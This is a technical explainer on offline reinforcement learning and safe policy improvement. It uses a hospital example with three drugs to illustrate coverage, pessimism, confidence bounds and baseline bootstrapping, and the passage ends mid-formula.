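# Safe deployment of policies learned from fixed datasets

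## Learning to act from records alone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical score and moves on to a new situation that depends partly on the action. The goal is to learn a rule for choosing actions that earns a high total score. The field's best-known successes, in games such as Go, came from trial and error in simulation, where losing a game does no harm. In offline reinforcement learning, the program has to learn such a rule from a fixed set of records that other decision-makers produced, without trying any actions itself. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising among the applications where fresh data are expensive, slow or risky to collect.

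A few terms recur throughout. The *state* is the description of the situation that the program receives; on a hospital ward it might hold a patient's blood pressure, test results and treatment so far. An *action* is one of the available choices, such as a drug or a dose. The *reward* is a number that scores what followed, say 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. One patient's run of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward it would earn if someone used it:

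V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, lets the designer give later rewards less weight. The average is over the trajectories that π would produce, but no such trajectories are available in the offline setting. The records come from the *behaviour policy*, which on a ward means the doctors' habits. These habits are usually also the *baseline policy*, the one now in use, which a new policy must match or beat.

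A policy's value reflects only what the reward measures. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a reward based on length of stay can favour sending patients home too early. The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, also assumes that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a partially observed version may fit medicine better, since a doctor sees symptoms and test results and has to infer the rest of the patient's condition.

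### Three drugs on one ward

Suppose a hospital ward has records of 1,000 patients with the same infection. Doctors gave drug A to 990 of them, and 792 (80%) survived. They gave drug B to the other 10, and 9 survived. Drug C is available, but nobody on the ward has ever prescribed it. Each patient receives one drug, once, so the example leaves out sequences of decisions. Assume for now that the doctors' choice of drug did not depend on how ill the patient was. Which of the three drugs should the hospital allow a learned policy to prescribe?

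A program that ranks drugs by recorded survival will prescribe B to everyone, based on ten patients. C has no recorded survival rate, so a simple table would leave its entry blank. Most current methods instead fit a function, often a neural network, that predicts an outcome from a description of the patient and the drug. This function returns a number for C just as it does for A. If that number happens to be 95%, the policy will prescribe C, and the first evidence about C will come from the patients who take it.

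*Coverage* is how well a dataset represents the situations a policy would encounter and the actions it would choose. It depends on the policy as well as the data. The same 1,000 records cover "always give A" very well, "always give B" barely, and "always give C" not at all.

### Two checks that are missing

In online reinforcement learning, the program acts while it learns. If it overrates C, it prescribes C, the patients do badly, and the estimate falls. Online learning therefore tends to correct overrated actions, but only after patients have been harmed. Levine and colleagues think that treating patients with a half-trained policy is out of the question, and that clinicians would be hard to persuade to use even a fully trained one. Some methods combine online and offline learning by reusing old data, including data from earlier versions of the policy, while continuing to collect new experience.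 Many of the algorithms now run offline began this way. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) attribute these algorithms' frequent failure on fixed datasets to that origin, because their designers counted on further interaction to correct mistakes.

In supervised learning, which trains a program on labelled examples, developers can test the program on examples they have set aside. A developer who wants a program to spot fractures on X-rays can hold back a thousand labelled images, run the program on them and count the errors. The count predicts future errors fairly well as long as future images resemble those in the test. On the ward, the developer could hold back 200 patient records and compare predicted with actual survival, but only for the drug each patient received, which was nearly always A. For a patient who took A and died, the records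 don't include what would have happened on B. Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering such "what if" questions. Standard tools assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, but offline reinforcement learning aims to choose actions that differ from those in the records.

The gap widens with sequences of decisions, even under generous assumptions. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem from 2011. Suppose an expert has marked the correct action in every recorded state, and a program that learns to copy the expert errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones. Over a sequence of H decisions, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the developers can also run the policy and have the expert mark the states it reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε. With 50 decisions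 and a 1% error rate, the bounds are 25 mistakes and half a mistake, ignoring a constant in both. They differ because one mistake can carry the policy into states unlike any in the records, where the 1% figure no longer applies and more mistakes follow. A hospital's records lack even the expert's marks, since they show only what doctors did, whether it was good or bad.

### The argument for caution

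The case for restricting what such a policy may do has four premises and a conclusion with two parts.

1. An offline learner cannot try out the actions it recommends.
2. The records hold few or no examples of some of those actions.
3. A search for the highest estimated value favours actions that look better than they are.
4. Where people resort to offline learning, a bad action is usually costly or impossible to undo.
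5. Therefore the people who deploy a policy should establish its reliability before they use it, and the policy's freedom to depart from current practice should shrink where the evidence is thin.

A bigger dataset does not necessarily supply the missing examples. Zhao notes that even a dataset with millions of entries may contain almost no information about an unusual treatment for an unusual kind of patient, and records of another million patients on drug A would not help the ward learn about drug C. More variety in treatment would help more. If the doctors had chosen among the three drugs at random, about 333 patients would have received each one, and most of the concern would disappear. But doctors rarely prescribe at random, and a policy can improve on theirs only by sometimes choosing differently.

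A program tends to pick overrated actions even when the records have no flaws. If a ward has ten drugs, each with a true survival rate of 80% and each given to ten patients, the chance that at least one drug shows ten survivors is about 68%. A program that picks the drug with the best record will then report 100% survival for a drug whose true rate is 80%. Prudencio and colleagues also note that, across whole trajectories, good behaviour is hard to separate from lucky behaviour when outcomes are partly random. The problem is worse for untried actions, because the data contain no outcomes to correct an inflated prediction. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes the result as a policy that treats unfamiliar actions as the best ones and carries them out confidently.

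The harm a bad action can do varies widely, even within medicine. Zhao contrasts a low-risk message to a patient, where cautious learning by trial may be acceptable, with a medication or device decision, which may need prior evidence and close oversight. When an action is cheap and harmless to try, trying it is often sensible, and the argument for learning from records alone is much weaker.

Caution can also do harm, which the premises leave out. If B really does save 90% of patients, a ward that stays with A loses about one extra patient in ten, and nobody will be able to tell which ones. Prudencio and colleagues make a more general criticism of methods that hold a policy close to the records, arguing that too much pessimism limits how good a policy the data can yield. So the conclusion also rests on a value judgement that harm from an unproven change matters more than benefit lost by waiting.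 That seems reasonable when A saves 80%, but whether the evidence for B is too thin depends on how well A does. If A saved 5%, nine survivors out of ten would be strong evidence for B despite the tiny sample, and refusing to use B would be hard to defend.

The ward can also accept some parts of a policy and restrict others. Zhao argues that uncertainty should determine whether a system recommends an action, defers, collects more information, works from a shorter list of actions or escalates to a human. The ward could take C off the list, require a senior doctor's agreement for B, and leave A to the policy. A learning algorithm can also build in caution through *pessimism*, which means considering every world that fits the data and choosing the policy whose worst case is best.

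### From batch learning to a stated level of confidence

Learning from fixed records is older than its present name. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem much as researchers pose it now: the learner does not interact with the system and receives only a set of four-part records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Their method, fitted Q iteration, estimates a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. The first round fits an ordinary regression that predicts the immediate reward. Every later round refits the regression on the same records with a new target:

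target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, Q is the previous round's estimate, and the maximum runs over all actions a′. The finished policy picks the action with the highest Q. Since the maximum covers every available action, including those that nobody took in s′, an overestimate for an untried action can enter the target for the step before it, and later rounds can carry it further back. Ernst and colleagues wanted a policy as close as possible to the optimal one, but their formulation did not cover whether the result would at least match the controller already in place. The name later changed from "batch" to "offline", which Levine and colleagues preferred because "batch" has other meanings in machine learning.

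In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh observed that existing methods could estimate a new policy's value from another policy's data but attached no confidence to the estimate. They proposed a *lower confidence bound*, a number that the true value has at most a chosen small probability of falling below. A few months later, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), they made such bounds a condition on the learning algorithm itself. They knew of only one earlier family of algorithms whose policies improved steadily, conservative policy iteration from 2002 and its derivatives. On their small test problem, that method needed more trajectories than their plots could show before it made its first change.

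Under their definition the user chooses two numbers. One is a performance floor. The other is an error probability, written δ. An algorithm is safe if

Pr( it returns a policy whose value is below the floor ) ≤ δ

A hospital might set the floor at 80% survival and δ at 5%. If many wards with the same patients and the same drugs each collected their own records and ran the algorithm, no more than about one in twenty should end up with a policy below the floor. The algorithm may also return "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. An algorithm that always did so would satisfy the definition but be useless, so Thomas and colleagues also ask for the policy with the best predicted performance among those that qualify. In his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Thomas ties the floor to the baseline, so that a new treatment policy for a sometimes fatal disease is safe to deploy only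 if it is, with high confidence, at least as good as what doctors do now.

Confidence in this sense differs from the certainty a model assigns to its own output. A network may predict 95% survival under C, or label that prediction "very certain", but it computed both from patients who took A and B, and neither is guaranteed to reflect how often such predictions are wrong. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) likewise argues that a high predicted value is not enough, and that the user needs a lower bound that is correct with a level of confidence fixed in advance. Thomas and colleagues add that calling a policy safe describes what the observed data justify believing, not how good the policy really is. C could be the best of the three drugs and still fail the test because the ward has no data on it.

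The guarantee also depends on the future resembling the past. Thomas gives the example of bacteria that become resistant to a treatment after a hospital has collected its records. An estimate from those records would still reflect the drug's old success rate, and δ does not account for that error.

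## What mathematics proves about untried actions

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose that drug C saves every patient in one possible world and kills every patient in another. The worlds are otherwise the same. Drug A saves 80% of patients in both, and doctors in both prescribe in the same way and never prescribe C. The two worlds therefore generate the same records with the same probabilities. A learning algorithm turns these records into a policy, so the policy will prescribe C equally often in both worlds, however much computing power the algorithm has.

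Let p be the share of patients who receive C under the learned policy, and let the rest receive A. The policy falls short of the best one by 20(1 − p) percentage points if C cures and by 80p points if C kills. At p = 0.2 both shortfalls are 16 points, and any other p makes one of them larger. Every algorithm therefore falls at least 16 points short in one of the two cases, however large the dataset.

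The ward need not give C to a fifth of its patients just because that policy has the smallest worst-case shortfall. In the world where C kills, the policy lowers survival from 80% to 64%. If the ward insists on doing no worse than it does now in either world, it must choose p = 0. Pessimism also leads to p = 0, because it ranks policies by worst-case survival and ignores how much better the ward might have done.

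Telling the worlds apart requires an assumption that links C to something doctors have tried. A pharmacologist who knows that C is chemically close to A might assume that their survival rates differ by at most ten points, which rules out both extremes. A neural network's prediction for C also depends on an assumption about how survival varies with a drug's description, but often nobody has stated or defended that assumption.

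### How a search finds overrated actions

A few trials of each drug remove the perfect tie, but choosing the drug with the best record still favours lucky ones. Suppose the ward also stocks 20 drugs that each truly save 70% of patients, and doctors have given each one to ten patients. The chance that any given one of these drugs shows nine or more survivors is 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 15%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 96%. If one does, a naive learner, which picks the drug with the highest recorded average, will abandon A, with its record of 80%, for a drug that saves 70%. On average, one more patient in every ten will then die.

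The error comes only from picking the highest of the 20 estimates, each of which is unbiased. More data reduce this error. With 100 patients per drug, the chance that any of the 20 estimates exceeds 80% falls to about 16%.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a more extreme example. One action succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 recorded trials. Another 999 actions succeed 1% of the time and have one trial each. The chance that at least one of the 999 succeeded on its only trial is above 99.99%, and when one did, the naive learner prefers it to the action that succeeds 99% of the time. The dataset contains ample evidence to identify the best action, and a learner that ranked actions by their lower confidence bounds would almost always choose it.

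A thousand actions is a less contrived number than it may sound. Buckman and colleagues compare the actions to policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states. Three drugs and ten types of patient already allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies, and most datasets contain good evidence about very few of them.

### A bound on the damage

Buckman and colleagues also prove a general bound on what such errors can cost. Let f(x) be the true value of an option x and f̂(x) its estimated value. Let x\* be the best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate, which the learner picks. The learner's *regret* is the value lost by picking x̂ instead of x\*, and it satisfies

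f(x\*) − f(x̂) ≤ minₓ { [f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + maxₓ { f̂(x) − f(x) }

The bracket f(x\*) − f(x) is how far option x falls short of the best one, and the bracket f(x) − f̂(x) is how much the learner underestimates x. Because the formula takes a minimum, one good option with a reasonable estimate is enough to keep the sum of these brackets small. The maximum at the end is the largest overestimate, so it is small only if the learner overestimates no option by much.

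The proof is short. For any option x, adding and subtracting two estimates gives

f(x\*) − f(x̂) = [f(x\*) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because x̂ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the overestimate of the chosen option, which can't exceed the largest overestimate. The first bracket, f(x\*) − f̂(x), equals [f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]. Since x was arbitrary, the inequality holds for whichever x makes the right-hand side smallest.

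On the ward with 20 extra drugs, suppose A's record is accurate and the luckiest of the others has a record of nine survivors out of ten. The minimum falls at the lucky drug, where it equals (80 − 70) + (70 − 90) = −10. The largest overestimate is 20, so the bound is 20 − 10 = 10 points, which equals the ward's actual loss. The bound is looser when the largest overestimate belongs to a drug too poor to rank first even so. If the records put a 10% drug at 60%, the learner overestimates it by 50 points but still chooses A.

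Underestimates matter much less. If one of the 70% drugs appears to save only 40% in the records, the learner avoids it and loses nothing. Underestimating A would matter because the learner might switch to a worse drug, unless a second drug also saved 80% and had an accurate record.

For sequences of decisions, the options are whole policies. Buckman and colleagues write the bound in terms of an uncertainty u(π), a limit that the error in the estimated value of policy π stays within, with high probability. A naive learner's guarantee requires u to be small for every policy. Subtracting α·u(π) from each estimate, with α between 0 and 1, changes the bound to

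regret ≤ min over π { shortfall of π + (1 + α)·u(π) } + (1 − α) · max over π { u(π) }

At α = 1 the last term vanishes, and the guarantee needs only one good policy with low uncertainty, though that policy's uncertainty counts double. The penalty must also differ between policies, since subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged.

Buckman and colleagues argue that naive learners will do about as badly as the bound allows on most real tasks, because most policies are bad and the dataset contains little information about most of them. This is a plausible guess, and the theorem doesn't depend on it. Their own experiments include an exception, a miniature version of the Atari game Freeway, where the naive learner was nearly optimal on moderately varied data and the pessimistic one did barely better than copying the behaviour policy.

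### Three sources of a policy's shortfall

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, follow the errors through a sequence of decisions and obtain an exact equation. At each step they compare the learner's estimate Q̂(s, a) with a target: the true average of the immediate reward plus the learner's estimated value of the next state. The error ι(s, a) is the target minus the estimate, so it is negative when the learner overrates an action. With π̂ for the learned policy and π\* for the best one, the shortfall of π̂ is

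−Σ E_π̂[ι(s, a)] + Σ E_π\*[ι(s, a)] + Σ E_π\*[Q̂(s, π\*) − Q̂(s, π̂)]

The sums run over the steps. E_π̂ averages over the situations and actions the learned policy would produce, and E_π\* averages over those the best policy would produce. Q̂(s, π) is the estimate for the action that π takes in s.

Jin and colleagues call −Σ E_π̂[ι], the sum of the overestimates along the learned policy's path, the *spurious correlation*. Unbiased errors would cancel on average for a policy chosen without looking at the records. But the same records determine both the errors and the policy, so the policy tends to pass through situations where the errors make it look better than it is.

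The *intrinsic uncertainty*, Σ E_π\*[ι], adds up the errors along the best policy's path. The best policy doesn't depend on the records, so selection doesn't affect this sum. The errors can still be large if the records contain little about that path, and Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove this source of loss. The remaining term, the *optimisation error*, is zero or negative whenever the learned policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

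For the ward that switches from A to a lucky drug with nine survivors out of ten, the spurious correlation is 20 points. The intrinsic uncertainty is zero because A's estimate is accurate, and the optimisation error is 80 − 90 = −10 points. The three terms add up to the true loss of 10 points.

Jin and colleagues propose pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts from each estimate a penalty at least as large as its likely error. With a probability chosen in advance, this makes the spurious correlation zero or negative, and the shortfall is then at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. The guarantee requires the recorded rewards and next states to come from the process the policy will face, an assumption that confounding violates, but it doesn't require the records to cover everything. If C is the best drug, however, the penalty along the best path is as large as the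 whole range of possible outcomes, so the guarantee would hold for any policy.

Whether pessimism is the best strategy depends on how one compares strategies. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies one-off choices in which every action has at least one record. The learners it compares score each action by its recorded average plus α/√n, where n is the action's number of records. A negative α gives a pessimistic learner, zero a naive one, and a positive α an optimistic one that favours actions with few records. Over a wide range of α, these learners all have the same worst-case regret up to a logarithmic factor. The paper also proves that an algorithm that is optimal on one problem must do arbitrarily worse than the best strategy on some other problem.

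Their case for pessimism is narrower. A pessimistic learner does well if the records contain plenty of data on at least one good action, while an optimistic learner needs plenty of data on every action worse than some good one. If chance decides which of k actions have plenty of data, pessimism has the smaller regret bound with probability at least 1 − 1/k, or 95% for 20 actions. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee smaller losses, though simulations also favoured pessimism. Doctors usually avoid treatments they know to be bad, so hospital records are likely to contain plenty of data on at least one decent treatment. Records that cover only bad treatments would favour an optimistic learner. A ward whose main aim is to do no worse than drug A has a separate reason for pessimism, because regret measures performance against the best drug rather than against drug A.

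### How much coverage is enough

Researchers usually measure coverage with a *concentrability coefficient*. For each pair of situation and action, they divide how often a policy would produce the pair by how often the pair appears in the records. A single policy's coefficient is the largest of these ratios. On the original ward, "always give A" has a coefficient of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. "Always give B" has a coefficient of 100, and "always give C" has an infinite one.

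Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, rank the common coverage assumptions by strength. The strongest requires the records to include every action in every situation that some policy can reach. A similar assumption limits the coefficient of every policy. The one they consider arguably the weakest requires only that the records include whatever one optimal policy would do.

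This weakest assumption is enough when the learner can keep a separate table entry for each situation and action. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best policy grows in proportion to S·H²·C\*/ε², where S is the number of states, H the number of decisions and C\* the best policy's coefficient. If C\* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy. This is a worst-case result, so a ward with good data on both A and B could still learn which is better while knowing nothing about C. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives a matching lower bound, using problems with only two actions, so the best pessimistic algorithms for such tables need as few samples as possible, up to logarithmic factors.

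These results take C\* as given, but a hospital that plans to collect data would like to know how good it can make the coverage. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the hospital must fix its prescribing policy before collection begins, perhaps so that an ethics board can approve it. Even with the best such policy, the number of patient histories needed in the worst case grows as

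A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²

where A is now the number of actions. A combination lock gives the idea. Suppose that patients recover only after one particular sequence of ten treatments, with three options at each step. Random prescribing finds the sequence in one patient out of 59,049. An experimenter who can adapt, and who can see from the patient's condition whether treatment is still on track, can work out one step at a time and needs at most about 30 patients.

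A long lock needs a separate state for each stage of progress, so the exponent can't exceed S − 1. The problem is manageable if either the number of states or the number of decisions is small and fixed. Starting from a policy nearly as good as the best one doesn't remove the exponential growth in the worst case. The bound doesn't apply if the learner can sample any situation and action directly, as in a simulator.

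### When good coverage is not enough

When patients differ so much that hardly any two are in the same state, a table is useless, so learners fit a function instead. The class of functions they choose from is *realisable* if it contains the true value function. Well-spread data and a realisable class of limited complexity are enough for accurate prediction in supervised learning, but several theorems show that they are not enough for offline reinforcement learning.

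Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, describe each situation and action by d numerical features. They assume that every policy's value function is exactly linear in those features and that the data is spread as evenly as possible over them. In the worst case, an algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value over H decisions with any useful accuracy. With ten features and ten decisions, that is nearly ten million samples, ignoring a constant. With one decision, the problem reduces to ordinary regression and is easy. Over longer sequences, the error can multiply each time it passes back a step.

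The bound can be avoided if the policy stays close to the one that produced the data, or if the function class satisfies stronger conditions than realisability. Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, find a similar contrast for decisions that continue indefinitely. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, but only polynomially when the evaluated policy stays close to the data.

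A fixed dataset may need to be very large even when it contains no noise. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) gives the learner the best set of situations and actions that anyone could choose in advance, with the exact reward and next-state probabilities for each. For decisions that continue indefinitely, some problems still require a dataset that grows roughly as (1/(1 − γ))^d. Some of these problems are easy for a learner that can choose its next trial after seeing the last result.

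A two-state example shows how exact data can be uninformative. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the value of a state is an unknown number θ times a single feature, which is 0.9 in the first state and 1 in the second. The records cover only the first state, which always gives no reward and leads to the second. The value of the first state must equal its reward plus the discounted value of the second:

0.9θ = 0 + 0.9 × θ

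Every θ satisfies this equation, so a million more records of the first state would not narrow down θ. As with drug C, different worlds fit the data equally well, even though the features and the linear formula are correct.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that these failures can occur even when the data cover the important states. Data that are spread well over features can still miss such states, but in the paper's construction every policy has a concentrability coefficient of at most 16. The function class contains only two candidates, one of which is the true value function of every policy. The learner makes one real decision, at the start, and the best choice differs between two families of possible worlds.

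Ignoring discounting, option 1 has a known payoff of 3/8. Option 2 leads to one of many "planted" intermediate states, and from there to a payoff of 1 with probability α or 0 otherwise. No policy can reach the remaining "unplanted" intermediate states, but they still appear in the records. They lead to a payoff of 0 or to an end state Z, whose payoff is never recorded.

| | World one | World two |
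|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of payoff 1 from a planted state (α) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Better option at the start | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Share of recorded moves from intermediate states that end in payoff 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share that end in payoff 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

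The overall shares match exactly, so a learner can tell the worlds apart only by working out which states are planted. To do that, it must see the same states repeatedly. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. If there are fewer records than about a twentieth of that cube root, then for every algorithm there is some world in which it loses, on average, at least a quarter of the difference between the two options.

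For a million states, this formula rules out learning only when there are five or fewer records, which is no practical obstacle. But 60 yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 2⁶⁰ states, and it then rules out learning from 52,000 records. A learner that could act could learn by trying both options a modest number of times, however many states there were.

Because records that include unreachable states may seem artificial, Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem that requires the data to come from a mixture of real policies. The number of records must then grow either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

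Stronger assumptions make learning possible again. One is *completeness*, which means that if the learner takes any function in its class and computes the exact average targets for the next round of fitted Q iteration, the result is also in the class. If the records also cover all policies well, fitted Q iteration works with a reasonable amount of data. Adding a single function to a class can destroy completeness. A second option is to assume only that the class is realisable, but require the records to cover every state that could follow any situation and action, reachable or not. A third applies when each action has only one possible next state. Foster and colleagues leave open whether using complete patient histories, instead of separate steps, would also avoid their bound. Ward staff can't easily confirm any of these conditions, because the conditions concern the true process, which staff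 know mainly through the same records.

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 retains the main limits and extends some of them. *A Tutorial* (2025) still uses the (d/2)^H bound to explain why feature coverage alone is insufficient. Two papers from 2026 consider learners that give extra weight to bad outcomes, as a hospital might want, instead of maximising the average. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) shows that the unavoidable shortfall for one broad family of such goals scales as √(C\*·S·H/K), where K is the number of recorded trajectories. If C\* quadruples, the same guarantee therefore requires four times as many trajectories.

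*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies an objective that reapplies risk aversion at every step, and proves that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the effective horizon. An earlier bound for the same objective, which holds even when the learner can query a simulator, contains the factor e^(|β|/(1 − γ)), where β sets the strength of the risk aversion. With |β| = 1, that factor is about 22,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 485 million at γ = 0.95.

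## Keeping the policy close to what the data support

An algorithm cannot learn about drug C from records that don't include it, but it can avoid acting on estimates based on few patients. The simplest way is to rank the drugs by a lower confidence bound on survival instead of by recorded survival.

### Ranking the three drugs

Hoeffding's inequality supplies such a bound for any outcome between 0 and 1. If n independent patients had an average outcome of μ̂, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is at least

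μ̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The ward's records then give:

| Drug | Patients | Recorded survival | Amount subtracted | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 990 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| B | 10 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| C | 0 | none | none | 0 |

There are no records of C, so the lower bound on its survival rate is zero. The learner picks A. The best single estimate of B's survival rate from the records is still 90%, even though its lower bound is 51%. B's lower bound would overtake A's if about 80 patients had taken B and 72 of them had survived. But a policy that always prescribes A will never produce those records, so someone would have to decide to collect them.

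Each bound in the table holds with 95% probability on its own. For all three to hold together with 95% probability, the learner can divide δ by three, which lowers the bounds for A and B to 0.75 and 0.45. The amounts subtracted grow slowly as the number of options increases. Even for the 59,049 policies that three drugs and ten types of patient allow, they would only slightly more than double. Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds because it uses only the range of the outcome. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives individual 95% bounds of about 0.78 for A and 0.61 for B. The learner chooses A in all of these cases.

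*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes more generally that the guarantee for this kind of choice depends only on how much the learner might underestimate the best option. If all the bounds hold, the chosen drug is at least as good as its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best drug's lower bound because the learner picked the highest. The best drug's lower bound is below its true survival rate by at most twice the amount subtracted, since the recorded average may already be too low by that amount before the learner subtracts it. If A is the best drug, the ward therefore loses at most about 9 points, however few patients took the others. If B is the best, the limit is about 90 points, which is too large to be useful.

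### Carrying the penalty back through a sequence

Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, makes the same subtraction at every step of a sequence. It starts at the last decision and works backwards:

1. For each situation and action, estimate from the records the average of the immediate reward plus the value already computed for the next situation. After the last decision, that value is zero.
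2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a).
3. Cut off the result at zero from below, and at the largest total that the remaining steps could pay from above.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the value of the situation one step earlier.

With a probability that the user chooses, the penalty must cover the error in the first line for every situation, action and step at once. In a table, a penalty of β/√(n + 1) will do, where n is the number of records for that situation and action and β is a large enough constant. When rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features, Jin and colleagues use

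Γ(s, a) = β · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

Here φ is the list of features of the situation and action, and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records. The penalty is small when many records have features similar to φ, even if none matches it exactly. An untried drug whose features resemble A's could therefore receive a small penalty, which is justified only if the linear model is right. The offline algorithm subtracts this penalty from its estimates, whereas online learners add a term of the same form to favor unfamiliar actions.

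The penalty on a later decision has to count in the value of earlier ones, as a two-day treatment shows. Suppose that doctors started 400 patients on A and 400 on B. Everyone on A had the same treatment on the second day, and 80% survived. Of those on B, 390 had a standard second treatment, with 60% survival, and 10 had a new one, which nine survived. A naive learner values the position after B at 90% and starts every patient on B. The Hoeffding penalty lowers the value of the new treatment to 0.51 and the standard one to 0.54, so the position after B is worth 0.54. The position after A is worth 0.74. The first-day penalty subtracts a further 0.06 from each, which leaves 0.48 for B and 0.68 for A, so the learner starts patients on A. Without the second-day penalty, it would still choose B because of the results from ten patients.

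The learned policy is guaranteed to fall short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. The proof follows the same three steps as in the ward example, with policies in place of drugs. A harmful action with few records gets a large penalty, which makes the algorithm less likely to choose it, so the bound doesn't depend on how many records such actions have. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property, because the bound is as good as if someone had told the algorithm in advance which situations and actions mattered. If the records cover the best path in a fixed proportion, four times as many trajectories halve the bound.

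The algorithm can therefore do better than the doctors who produced the records. If most of them chose badly but enough of them chose well, the many records of the bad choice do no harm. The argument also holds if the best policy is replaced by any other well-covered policy, including the baseline. But it limits the loss relative to the baseline only to twice the total penalty along the baseline's path, which may be large. A policy's worst-case value can also be a poor guide to how the policy compares with current practice. In a simulated grid, a related method that maximised worst-case value learned to stay in the middle, where the records were most plentiful, and ignored the goal.

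### Copying the baseline where records are thin

That grid experiment comes from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019). The paper's own algorithm departs from the baseline only where the records are plentiful. The user supplies the baseline's action probabilities and a threshold N, and the algorithm counts how often each action was taken in each situation. Where the count is below N, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. In each situation, all the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those recorded at least N times. The algorithm then recomputes the values under the new policy, using a model fitted to the recorded frequencies, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

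Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such update with four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough records? | New probability | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but too few records support it, so its share stays at 0.2. Action 1 has the lowest estimate and keeps its share of 0.1 for the same reason. The looser variant may reduce the share of an action with few records but not increase it. This variant usually did better in simulation, but the theorem described below does not apply to it. On the ward, with a threshold of 50, the main algorithm would keep A at 99%, B at 1% and C at zero, which is what the doctors already do.

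The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2·S·k·2^S / δ ) ) − estimated gain

V is the largest possible value, S is the number of situations and k is the number of actions. The estimated gain is the new policy's improvement over the baseline in the fitted model. The factor 2^S appears because the fitted probabilities of the next situation must be accurate for every group of situations.

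How many records does this take? Laroche and colleagues also give a count condition, derived from earlier work, under which no copying is necessary. If every situation and action has at least

N = ( 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) · ln( 2·S·k·2^S / δ )

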